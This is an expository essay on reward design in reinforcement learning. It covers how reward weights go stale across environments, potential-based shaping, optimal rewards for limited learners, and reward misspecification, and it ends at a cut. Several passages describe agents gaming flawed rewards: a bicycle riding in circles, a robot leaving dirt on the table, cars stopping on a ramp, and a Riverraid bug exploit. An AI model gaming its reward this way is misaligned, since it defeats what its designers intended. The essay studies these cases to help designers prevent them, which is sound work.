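| C | 40 s, 0 hits | 30 s, 2 hits | 20 s, 8 hits | 1.67 to 5 | Brisk |

On all these levels, the designer still wants the brisk crossing, because it is the fastest with at most 2 hits. On level B, however, going from brisk to reckless saves 20 seconds for 3 extra hits, or 6.67 seconds per hit. At w = 4, a hit subtracts only as many points as 4 seconds do. The reckless run scores −56 and the brisk one −64, so a well-trained courier chooses the reckless run and takes 4 hits.

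The same weight is not stale for the studio whose courier needs four seconds of repairs per hit. On level B, its reckless run takes 56 seconds including repairs, while its brisk run takes 64.

On level C, each hit saves half as many seconds as on level A, so both ends of the range of working weights are half as high. The weight of 4 still works, but a weight of 9 would make the courier take the careful crossing, which is ten seconds slower than necessary.

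A designer who tunes on levels A and B together can use any weight from 6.67 to 10, and for A and C the shared range is 3.33 to 5. But no weight works on both B and C, because C's range ends at 5 and B's starts at 6.67. A compromise of w = 6 is worse than a weight tuned for either level, because it produces the wrong behavior on both. The courier is reckless on level B, where it scores −64 against −66 for the brisk run, and careful on level C, where it scores −40 against −42.

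The gap also confirms that this designer has no fixed exchange rate between time and hits. A fixed rate would fall within the working range on every level, but the ranges for B and C don't overlap.

### Goals that no weight can select

On level D, a new obstacle makes the brisk crossing slower and more dangerous. The careful crossing still takes 40 seconds with no hits, and the reckless one 20 seconds with 4 hits, but the brisk one now takes 36 seconds with 2 hits. The brisk crossing is still the fastest within the limit, so the designer still wants it.

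The brisk route beats the careful crossing only if −36 − 2w > −40, which means w is below 2, and beats the reckless one only if −36 − 2w > −20 − 4w, which means w is above 8. No value of w meets both conditions, so the courier never takes the brisk route. It is reckless up to w = 5 and careful above that.

A courier that tosses a coin to choose between the careful and reckless crossings averages 30 seconds and 2 hits. The brisk crossing also takes 2 hits but is 6 seconds slower, so it scores 6 points less than the coin toss at every value of w. It now lies behind the straight line between the other two crossings, rather than at a corner of the set of achievable totals, so no value of w makes it the best.

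The designer would not accept the coin toss as a substitute, though, because no individual run takes 30 seconds with 2 hits. Half of the runs take 4 hits, and the other half take 40 seconds. A designer who cared only about averages over many runs might accept it, but maximizing the score would not single it out. At w = 5, the careful and reckless crossings both score −40, and so does every mixture of the two. Methods that impose a limit directly and adjust the weight until the courier meets it face the same tie.

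A different component can make the brisk crossing a corner again. If the designer replaces the penalty per hit with one that applies only to hits after the second, the brisk crossing incurs no penalty on any of the four levels. The reckless crossing has 2 excess hits on levels A, B and D, and 6 on level C. With any deduction above 10 points per excess hit, the brisk crossing scores highest on all four. This threshold still depends on the levels, since one three times as long as A would need a deduction above 15. But the deduction no longer has an upper limit, so the designer can choose a large number.

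### Separate rewards for separate race tracks

The best-documented case of weights that differ by environment is GT Sophy, an agent that Sony AI trained to race in Gran Turismo Sport. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) reports that a team of four GT Sophy cars lost to four of the best human players by 70 points to 86 in July 2021. The team won the rematch that October by 104 to 52.

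"Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning" describes the reward as a "hand-tuned linear combination" of components. The agent earned reward for progress along the track and for gaining on opponents. It lost reward for going off course, touching walls, letting the tyres slip and colliding, with extra deductions for some types of collision. The researchers used separate weights for each of three tracks. Each track also had its own car, from a fast road car at Dragon Trail Seaside to a racing car capable of more than 300 km/h at the Circuit de la Sarthe, so layout and physics changed together.

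At Sarthe, the team had to change the formulas as well as the weights. On the other tracks, the off-course penalty was the time spent off course multiplied by the square of the car's speed, but at Sarthe it was proportional to the speed itself. The paper explains that speeds there were much higher, which would have made the squared values extremely large, and that corners were particularly easy to cut.

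Under the squared formula, the penalty for a second off course is four times as large at 300 km/h as at 150 km/h, while the progress reward for a second of normal driving is only twice as large. Doubling the speed therefore doubles the number of seconds of normal driving needed to offset a second off course. Under the formula used at Sarthe, that number stays constant. So a fixed weight on the squared penalty represents a different trade-off in a faster car, even on the same track.

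The weights also varied within the track. In Sarthe's first and final chicanes (tight sequences of bends), the team doubled the off-course penalty and switched off the passing bonus so that the agent would not cut corners to overtake. Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* uses Sarthe to show how an agent might learn to cut corners without an off-track penalty. At Lago Maggiore, the third track, Wurman and colleagues tested an agent trained without the penalty. The share of laps that stayed within the course fell from 98% to 90%, and its laps were about 0.6 seconds slower.

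Collisions at Sarthe come closest to the situation on level D. The team found it particularly hard to train the agent to avoid collisions there. Increasing the penalty for any collision made the agent very timid, so they instead added a penalty for "unsporting" collisions. It applied on straights when the agent hit another car from behind or from the side, and in bends to all collisions except those where an opponent hit the agent from behind.

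It looks as though no weight on the original penalty could have produced the driving the team wanted. Raising the penalty moved the agent from too rough to too timid, and adding a new component solved the problem. But Wurman and colleagues don't describe a fine search over the penalty's weight, so a suitable value may have existed. The timid behaviour may also have come from how the agent learned, and a fully trained agent might have driven differently under the same weights.

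Even a single race seemed to need different rewards at different points. At Sarthe, eight cars accelerate from a standstill into the first chicane, and races against humans always began with some bumping. The team tried many variations of the reward before test drivers accepted the agent's starts. In the October race, the agent used a policy that started well for the first 2,100 metres, then switched to a slightly more competitive one. But the same drivers got similar results in a friendly rematch against the starting policy alone, so the switch may not have mattered much.

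The team thought it worthwhile to tune separate weights for each track, but a single set might also have worked. The agent in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* used one set of reward parameters at Monza, Tokyo and Spa, with a faster car at Monza, and beat the best human lap at all three. That agent drove alone, so its reward didn't have to balance speed against avoiding contact with other cars. One set may have been enough because there were fewer conflicts between the reward's components.

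The list of components has been more stable than the weights. The automatically generated rewards in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) generally covered the same categories as the hand-written one: progress, collisions, track violations and passing.

### Tuning one set of weights for several environments

A designer who knows that the levels will vary can tune the weights on several at once. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes how a change to the reward often corrects the robot's behaviour in one environment but breaks it in another, so the designer has to revise the reward many times.

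Two studies compared designing a reward for each environment separately with designing one reward for all of them together. In the first, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set reward weights for five small grid maps. Each map showed the path that a hidden "true" reward would produce, and participants had to find weights that reproduced it. In the second, people designed rewards for a robot arm that had to move around a person and fragile objects. Averaged over the two studies, designing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time. The researchers then used a statistical method to combine the separate rewards into one. In new environments, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour was 69.8% smaller under the combined reward than under the jointly tuned one.

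In the grid study, a single reward had generated all five paths, so weights that worked on every map existed. People still needed much longer to find them than to find separate weights for each map. This makes sense because weights that work on several maps must lie where all the working ranges overlap, and adding maps can shrink that region but never enlarge it. Participants always did the separate version first, which the researchers say may have put it at a slight disadvantage, so the true difference could be larger.

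A smaller overlap makes a good weight harder to find, but it rules out more bad ones. For the courier's designer, adding level B rules out a weight of 4, which had looked good on level A alone.

### When the exact weight hardly matters

*Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, a study of simulated arm movements, provides the clearest evidence that the range of weights that work can be very wide. Its reward has a bonus for completing the task, a penalty for the distance between the finger and the target, and an optional penalty for effort. In one task, the simulated person has to press whichever of four buttons matches the colour on a display.

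The researchers tried bonus weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 8, 50 and 100. Without the effort penalty, the finger pressed the right button in 100% of trials at every weight from 0.5 to 100. At weights of 0 and 0.25, it usually approached the button but failed to press it. Changing the distance weight between 0.1 and 10 also barely affected the success rate when there was no effort penalty.

A range this wide makes sense if the components hardly compete. The finger has to get close to a button to press it, so the distance penalty and the bonus favour much the same movement. The effort penalty conflicts with both, because every movement takes effort. Effort weights of 2 or more tended to reduce success, depending on how the researchers measured effort. With three of their four measures, weights above 10 left the agent unable to complete the task, or able to press only the nearest button. The obvious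 weights to check first on a new level are those between components that favour opposing behaviour.

In the tracking task, the fingertip had to follow a moving sphere for ten seconds, and the agent earned the bonus at every time step the fingertip was inside it. No weight above 1 worked well there. A weight of 8, the researchers' standard value for the button task, gave worse tracking than no bonus at all, although any weight from 0.5 to 1 would have worked in both tasks.

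The study's explanation is that repeated bonuses add up. At 20 time steps per second, the rate at which the study measured the fingertip's position, a perfect ten-second run would collect 200 bonuses, worth 100 points even at a weight of 0.5. The button task gives a bonus only once per press, or ten times in an episode of ten trials.

But a large total doesn't by itself explain why tracking got worse. If the weight on one component rises and the others stay fixed, the best policy can never have less of that component than before. To see this, let π be the best policy at weight w and π′ the best at a higher weight w′. Each scores at least as well as the other at its own weight. Adding the two inequalities cancels everything except

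(w′ − w)(F(π′) − F(π)) ≥ 0

where F is the total of the component in question. So F(π′) is at least as large as F(π). In the tracking task, this component counts the time steps spent inside the sphere. A fully optimised agent should therefore have stayed inside at least as much with a bonus weight of 8 as with a weight of 1, apart from small effects of discounting. Since the trained agents stayed inside less, they had probably not found the best policy for their reward.

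The tracking result is therefore about learning, and the weight of 8 was not stale in the strict sense. Large bonuses did less harm in the button task, where agents still reached 100% success but took longer to learn. Training took 12 million steps at a weight of 8, 17 million at 50 and 24 million at 100.

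## Shaping terms and weights fitted to one learner

Designers choose some reward weights that have little to do with the goal because those weights help a particular learning algorithm do better with a particular amount of training.

### How shaping terms backfire

Designers add shaping terms, such as a bonus for getting closer to the goal, so that the agent gets feedback before its first success. Booth and colleagues gave a grid game to 30 people with reinforcement learning experience. Of these participants, 97% added shaping, even though every algorithm available to them could learn from the success metric alone.

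In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near its starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer.

A newer example is Wipe, a task in which a simulated robot arm cleans a table with a sponge. Its standard reward includes a bonus for touching the table. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues, 2024) found that a policy could earn more by leaving some dirt and keeping the sponge on the table than by cleaning everything quickly.

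A shaping term can also work well on one level and fail on the next. Suppose level A is 40 metres long and the courier runs at up to 2 metres per second. The designer adds 0.6 points for every metre the courier moves towards the exit, with no deduction for moving away. All three crossings head straight for the exit, so each gains 24 points and their ranking doesn't change. Running back and forth on a safe stretch lowers the total, because in two seconds the courier gains 1.2 points for movement and loses 2 for time.

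A later level gives the courier boots that double its speed. Running back and forth for two seconds now earns it 2.4 points and still loses it 2, so its score rises the longer it delays the delivery. The weight of 0.6 is now stale, although the designer's goal hasn't changed.

### Shaping that leaves the best policies alone

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which shaping terms are safe in every environment. The designer first chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the shaping term is

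F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of a reward for every step of delay. They proved that adding such a term leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever the environment's dynamics, the rules that determine which state follows an action. They also proved that any term without this form changes the best policies in some environment.

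A run of three steps, from s₀ to s₃, is enough to show why the first half is true. The discounted total of the shaping term is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After n steps, the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero wherever a run ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left. In a run that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Since −Φ(s₀) depends only on where the agent starts, shaping shifts every policy's score by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

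This argument doesn't use the dynamics, so it holds equally well on a longer level or a slippery one. It also holds for any weight, because multiplying the term by c gives another term of the same form, with potential cΦ. A potential-based shaping term therefore doesn't change which policy is best, whatever its weight, so the weight cannot go stale in that sense.

The courier's designer can repair the bonus by deducting 0.6 points for every metre the courier moves away from the exit. The potential is then −0.6 times the distance to the exit, and every completed run collects exactly 24 points from the bonus if rewards are not discounted. Running back and forth with the boots on earns nothing and still uses up time.

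The condition about endings is easy to miss. If a time limit stops the courier 10 metres short of the exit, it has collected only 18 points, so runs that end closer to the exit earn more from the term. To keep the guarantee, the designer must set the potential to zero at that ending too, which adds the missing 6 points on the last step.

The second half of the theorem is easiest to understand without discounting. If a term gives the same total on every path between the same two states, those totals define a potential. Otherwise, some two paths with the same start and end earn different totals. Someone could build a level where these paths are the only options and the original reward slightly favours the one with the lower shaping total. Adding the term would then reverse the choice. But this level may be very different from the one the designer used to tune the reward, which is why tuning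 didn't reveal the problem with the courier's one-sided bonus.

The theorem doesn't cover learning speed. It holds even for a potential that rises as the courier gets further from the exit, which would probably slow learning. It also doesn't cover agents that stop short of the best policy, since the shaping term can still affect where they stop. Potential-based shaping also leaves the faults of the original reward in place. On level B, the best courier at w = 4 is reckless with or without the shaping.

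### Learned rewards and new dynamics

The theorem creates a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. A reward and its potential-based variants have the same best policies, so demonstrations of those policies fit all of them equally well. The program may therefore learn a reward with a shaping term nobody intended.

This would do no harm if the term always used the state the agent actually reaches. However, many learned rewards are functions of the current state and action. Suppose the true reward is r(s) and, under the old dynamics, action a in state s leads to state T(s, a). The learned reward could then be

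r(s) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

On a level with new dynamics, the same action leads to a different state, but the shaping formula still uses the potential of the state it used to lead to. The potentials no longer cancel, so the best policy can change.

For example, a program that watches couriers on level A might learn a bonus for pressing "right", because that always moves the courier closer to the exit there. On a mirror-image level, the courier would collect the bonus by running away from the exit.

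Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine studied this problem in their work on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward model to distinguish demonstrations from an agent's own behaviour. They looked for learned rewards that still produce the right policy when the dynamics change. If the true reward depends only on the state and the environment meets some further assumptions, such a reward must also depend only on the state.

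The same caution applies to hand-written rewards. A penalty on motor effort is reasonable if the designer cares about effort itself, but a bonus for an action that merely tends to lead to good outcomes is based on the old dynamics.

### The best reward for a limited learner

Potential-based shaping is a natural choice for an agent that will eventually find the best policy. Real agents often run out of training time, memory or planning capacity before they find it, and a reward that changes the best policy may then give better results.

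Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the *optimal reward* for a given agent. They begin with a set of candidate rewards, a distribution of environments, and a fitness function F, which scores everything that happens in the agent's lifetime. The optimal reward is

r* = the candidate r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the history produced when this agent learns from r in an environment drawn from the distribution. Both the agent and the environments are part of the definition, so a change in either can change the optimal reward even when the fitness function stays the same.

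Their first example is the grid game that Booth and colleagues later adapted. In both versions, food and water are in different corners, and the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. The original grid is 6 × 6, with walls between its four quarters. Each meal prevents hunger for one step, and after a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each step. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, over a lifetime of 75,000 steps.

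Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each made up of four numbers, on an agent that used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that gradually improves its estimate of how much future reward each action will bring. The best reward was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Thirst doesn't count towards fitness, and an agent that could plan perfectly would drink even without a thirst penalty, because it needs to drink before it can eat. This learner, however, did better with a small penalty. Its fitness was highest when being thirsty while hungry lowered its reward by an extra 0.04 per step. Every reward that beat the best one that ignored thirst penalized thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. Some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agent rarely ate.

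*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer account of the same research by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, explains how negative rewards encourage exploration in a similar game. The agent starts with value estimates close to zero. If ordinary steps earn slightly less than zero, actions it has tried soon look worse than ones it hasn't, so it explores. Over a lifetime of fixed length, subtracting a constant from the reward on every step lowers every policy's total equally. This doesn't change how the policies rank, but it can make a large difference to how this learner behaves.

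In that game, the agent has to open boxes to find food. The researchers searched 54,000 rewards under two conditions. In one, the agent's lifetime was 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the other, the lifetime was 20,000 steps and food appeared only in the second half. The best reward in each condition favoured opening boxes, even though opening a box adds nothing to fitness by itself. When both boxes were closed, opening one raised the agent's reward by 0.12 per step in the first condition and by 0.04 in the second. The fitness function and learning algorithm were the same in both conditions, but the lifetimes differed, so it is hard to attribute the difference to the food schedule alone.

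### Preferences and parameters

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, argues that the usual practice of writing one reward confuses two jobs: expressing what the designer wants and guiding the agent's learning. Sorg advises designers to use a separate reward for each. The designer's reward expresses the designer's preferences and is used to evaluate the agent. The agent's reward is a parameter of the agent, and the designer can choose whichever one leads to the best evaluation. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, likewise treat choosing an agent's internal rewards as an optimisation problem, judged by the designer's goals.

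A game called Fish-or-Bait shows how much the designer's reward and the agent's reward can differ. The designer's reward is 0.04 for eating a worm and 1 for eating a fish. Worms are easy to get, but to catch a fish the agent must carry a worm to another corner of the grid without eating it. Sorg searched for the best reward to give the agent for lifetimes between 1,000 and 50,000 steps.

For lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps, the best reward produced an agent that ate almost only worms. The best reward for lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more produced an agent that fished. Learning to fish took about 12,000 steps, which in a short lifetime left too little time to make up for the slow start. The designer valued a fish at 25 worms throughout, so someone who read the agents' rewards as the designer's preferences would have wrongly concluded that those preferences had changed.

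At every lifetime length, the agent did better on its specially chosen reward than on the designer's own, even after Sorg shifted the designer's reward by the best constant. This is partly built into the method, because a complete search can't choose a worse reward than the designer's if the designer's is among the candidates. But the best reward depends on the agent, the environment and the length of the lifetime. Sorg also reports that, for some agents and environments, even the best potential-based shaping does worse than other rewards. Designers may have to choose between the reward that most helps their present learner and one they can safely reuse.

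### Overfitting a reward to a learning context

Booth and colleagues measured how strongly a reward's success depends on the learner. They define a *learning context* as an algorithm, its hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and an environment. Suppose a designer has tested rewards in some contexts D₁, drawn from a wider range D. With M as the metric, reward r₁ is overfitted to D₁ if another reward r₂ exists such that

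M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁), but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

where each term is the average metric of agents trained on that reward in those contexts.

Because the environment is part of the context, this definition includes weights that fit one level too closely. If most of the courier's levels resemble level B, then w = 4 is overfitted to level A. A weight of 12 makes the courier too cautious on level A, so it does worse there, but it does better on the others.

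The paper's computational experiments varied the learner while keeping the rules of the game the same, so they apply to changed environments only by analogy. In the first set, the researchers trained ten Q-learning agents for each combination of setting and reward, using 5,196 rewards. They ranked the rewards by how much time the agents spent not hungry and checked whether the ranking changed when they changed a setting. In the second set, they compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that participants in their user study had written.

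| Change in the learner | Rewards | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discount factor 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO or Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C or DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO or DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN or Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
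| A2C or Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

(PPO, A2C and DDQN are widely used algorithms that train neural networks.)

The measure is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.07 means that about 53.5% of pairs of rewards are in the same order in both rankings, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

For some rewards, the discount factor made a large difference. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents with a discount factor of 0.8 were not hungry for about 94,000 of the 400,000 training steps, compared with about 13,000 for agents with a discount factor of 0.99. The researchers had picked this reward because it showed a large gap, but they then trained 1,000 more agents per setting to confirm it.

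The best reward also changed in every comparison except the one between PPO and A2C. Both performed best with the plain metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], which has no shaping terms.

I would not rely on the correlations alone to measure overfitting. Many rewards probably have similar scores, so with only ten agents each, even repeating the same experiment would change their ranking. Changing the discount factor also affects both how the agent learns and which policy is best under a reward. The learning-rate comparison avoids that second problem, and its correlation is still only 0.11.

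### What 30 designers submitted

In the user study, each participant had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and hyperparameters for the same game. The researchers later retested every reward the participants had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a participant as having overfitted if a discarded reward clearly beat the submitted one under at least one of the algorithms. This happened to 15 of the 22 participants (68%) who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easier layouts.

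One participant tried the weights [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], under which DDQN agents spent about 138,000 of a million steps not hungry. The participant then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], under which DDQN agents spent about 1,000 steps not hungry.

The 68% comes from a test that was easy to fail. Participants tried about four rewards on average, so the test compared a typical submission with three others under three algorithms, and a lead of 20,000 steps in a million for one of the others was enough to count against it. Even so, the example shows how badly a designer can choose when testing each reward with whatever learner happens to be in use.

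A separate test did change the environment. The researchers computed near-optimal policies for each submitted reward, using the participant's own discount factor, so slow or unlucky learning could not affect the result. They then checked whether these policies scored as well on the success metric as a policy computed for that metric directly. Of the submitted rewards, 83% passed with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 47% passed with them in opposite corners, so 53% of participants had written rewards that failed to encode the task in at least one layout.

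One participant submitted the reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which passed in the easier layout and failed in the harder one. An agent that waits at the water earns 0.5 on almost every step. Eating earns an extra 0.5 per step, but thirst returns after about ten steps on average, and each step of the thirsty walk back earns 0.55 less than waiting. If the food is three steps away, the shortest distance in the smaller version of the grid, a trip gains roughly 3.5 points from eating and loses 1.5 on the way back. At nine steps, the longest distance, the agent is more likely than not to be thirsty before it arrives, and the trip gains about 2 points and loses about 3.5, so the best policy is to stay at the water. The best policy under the same reward therefore changes with the layout, as it does for the courier's w = 4 between levels A and B.

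Participants knew that their reward had to work in every layout, and the game placed the food and water at random each time they trained an agent. But someone who trained only the required three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing the food and water in opposite corners.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the problem and once as a hyperparameter to help the algorithm learn. This is close to Sorg's separation, and it lets the designer return to the original problem specification when the learner or the level changes.

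### Tuning the reward and the learner together

If the best weights depend on the hyperparameters, tuning one and then the other may miss good combinations. Dierkes and colleagues trained PPO agents in Lunar Lander on a grid of 100 values of a reward weight and 100 values of a hyperparameter, with ten training runs for each pair. The best weight on distance to the landing pad changed greatly with the hyperparameters, while the best weight on tilting hardly changed.

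They then used a search algorithm to tune the hyperparameters and reward weights together, judging each agent by a separate measure of success. The benefit was clearest for a simulated humanoid that had to walk as far as possible. With SAC, another common learning algorithm, the standard settings scored 3,273. Tuning only the hyperparameters raised the score to 4,881, tuning only the reward weights to 5,284, and tuning both to 6,033. For a simpler four-legged robot, tuning both was no better than tuning the hyperparameters alone.

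The best weights for Lunar Lander also differed between algorithms. The weight on distance was 3.1 times the weight on speed for PPO, and 2.2 times for SAC. Each ratio comes from the single best result of a search, so the difference could arise because a wide range of ratios works well. The paper advises using each set of weights only with the hyperparameters found alongside it. Joint tuning fits the weights better to one learner in one environment, but that is no reason to expect them to work with a different learner or environment.

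### Watching the components during training

Designers can also look inside the trained agent to see which components drive its choices. Many algorithms learn a value Q(s, a), the expected future reward after taking action a in state s. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, train the agent to predict a separate value for each component. The total is then

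Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + … + wₖQₖ(s, a)

for the same reason that a policy's score is a weighted sum of its component totals.

They also define a component's *influence* as how much the next update to the agent's action would change without that component. Because the components' values are summed, influence is proportional to the component's weight times the slope of its value with respect to the action.

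In Lunar Lander, the shaping terms for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training. According to the paper, this suggests that the agent may rely on them too much.

In another test, a two-legged robot had to walk over obstacles. An untrained robot falls far more often than it makes progress, so early in training the penalty for falling far outweighed the reward for moving forward, and some agents learned to stand still. MacGlashan and colleagues started the weight on falling at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, which increased early forward progress and sped up learning. Knox and colleagues recommended this kind of temporary help for collision penalties.

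The paper's agents eventually learned good policies in both tasks without these changes, so the gain was in speed and diagnosis. The method should also help a designer whose agent misbehaves on a new level, since it shows which component led to a bad decision. But it can't supply the new weight, because the predicted values describe the agent's current policy, and an agent retrained with new weights may behave quite differently.

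## Wrong weights, wrong measures and missing components

When an agent misbehaves, its reward may have the wrong weights, measure the wrong quantity or leave out something the designer cares about. The weights are the easiest part to change, but they may not be what is wrong. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately built flawed rewards and measured which flaws did harm.

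### Three ways a reward can be wrong

Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of misspecification, using road traffic as an example. Suppose a city wants short commutes and gentle driving, because hard acceleration raises carbon emissions.

- *Misweighting* means having the right components with the wrong relative importance. The city's reward counts both commute time and acceleration but deducts too little for acceleration, so the cars emit too much.
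- A *wrong measure* captures the same concept through a different quantity (the paper's term is "ontological"). The city might reward high average speed instead of short commutes, since both seem to describe a road without congestion.
- A *wrong scope* restricts the measurement to certain places or times. If the city monitors speed only on highways, because monitoring every road would cost too much, the congestion may move to local streets.

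A policy can raise average speed and still make the average commute longer. In one of the paper's simulations, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. A model of human driving controls most of the cars, and the trained policy controls the rest. When the researchers rewarded average speed, policies with small neural networks merged and slowed the highway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped on the ramp, so the highway cars, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down. The average speed went up, but the average commute got longer because passengers were stuck on the ramp.

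### Nine flawed rewards

The experiments cover four simulated tasks, in which agents controlled traffic, set pandemic restrictions for a population modelled on Austin, Texas, gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. For each task, the researchers chose a "true" reward to stand for the intended goal. They then trained agents on flawed versions of it and scored the resulting policies on the true one. To see whether more capable agents did worse, they mainly varied network size, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the task.

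| Task | Flaw in the reward | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Deducts too little for acceleration | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Deducts too little for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes |
| Pandemic | Deducts too little for harm to health | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commute time | Wrong measure | Yes |
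| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Wrong measure | Yes |
| Riverraid | Includes a penalty for shooting | Wrong measure | No |
| Diabetes | Uses medical risk instead of financial cost | Wrong measure | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Wrong scope | Yes |

One of the four misweightings lowered the true reward, compared with four of the five other errors.

In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped sharply once the networks passed a certain size. The environment, components and weights stayed the same, but the larger networks learned higher-scoring behaviour that the smaller ones did not. A designer who tunes weights with a small network may therefore have to tune them again for a larger one, even if the levels never change.

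### How far to trust the count

Nine rewards are too few to establish that wrong weights are the milder error. If the five failures were distributed at random among the nine rewards, there would be a one-in-six chance that at most one fell on a misweighted reward.

The outcome also depends on how far off the weights are. A deduction that is slightly too low may leave the best policy unchanged, while one close to zero has almost the same effect as a missing component. The pandemic reward that ignores political cost is missing a component, although the paper lists it as a wrong measure. If we count it as a misweighting with a weight of zero, the comparison becomes two out of five against three out of four.

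Whether the diabetes result is a failure depends on whose goal counts as the true one. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. The safer treatment cost more overall, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. That is a failure for a patient who has to minimise expense, but a patient who cares mostly about health would call it an improvement.

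For Riverraid, the paper lists no harm from the reward that gives too little weight to smooth movement, but that entry seems to come from varying the size of the network. When the researchers varied the length of training instead, the true reward at first rose along with the flawed one and then fell, so on that evidence two of the four misweightings did harm.

The paper also includes five sets of policies that one of its authors labelled acceptable or problematic. Two of the sets come from misweighted traffic rewards, with 7 of 10 policies labelled problematic in one and 9 of 12 in the other. The study has only two such rewards, so one of these sets appears to belong to the reward listed as harmless. The labels are relative to the other policies, so they don't prove that the weights were at fault, but they are another reason not to rely on the figure of one in four.

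All the networks were small by current standards. The researchers chose their trusted reference policies from the small to middle part of their size range, with between 4 and 192 hidden units. None of the experiments took reward weights that worked in one environment and used them in another, so the results concern weights that were wrong from the start rather than weights that went stale.

### Repairing flawed rewards

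Work from 2025 and 2026 has looked more at how to repair flawed rewards than at which flaw does the most harm. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, return to the environments from the 2022 study. (*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way the designer didn't intend.) Their method keeps the designer's reward and adds a learned correction:

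repaired reward(s, a, s′) = designer's reward(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

where g is a neural network that can assign a different correction to every step from a state s to a state s′. To train it, someone compares the agent's runs with runs from a reference policy, such as an older system. When the designer's reward ranks a pair wrongly, the method prefers to lower the reward for the worse run, not to raise it for the better one. The paper reports that this matched or beat all the alternatives it tested, including learning a reward from scratch, and that correcting a few steps may be enough.

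Such a correction can do more than change the weights. For example, it could penalise stopping on the ramp without changing the reward for speed anywhere else. So the method's success doesn't show that the original rewards only needed better weights.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) treats choosing components and choosing weights as separate problems. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, jointly select a small set of measurable components. The method then generates hypothetical pairs of component totals, collects judgments about which is better, and fits weights to those judgments, all without running the environment.

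The tests of the method covered pandemic rules, insulin doses and highway driving. The fitted rewards matched the true reward's ranking of runs more closely than rewards written directly by a language model did. Giving the language model an extremely detailed description of the true reward often helped no more than giving it none. This suggests that stating what matters doesn't reliably produce a reward with the right balance. But the competing rewards could differ in their components as well as their weights, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

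Some failures don't require a change to the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed reward signals from environments that leave loopholes open, though it calls the boundary fuzzy. In Riverraid, some of Pan and colleagues' agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued. They survived without firing a shot, which is what they were rewarded for. It would be more natural to fix the bug than to look for new weights.

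### Why a missing component can do more harm

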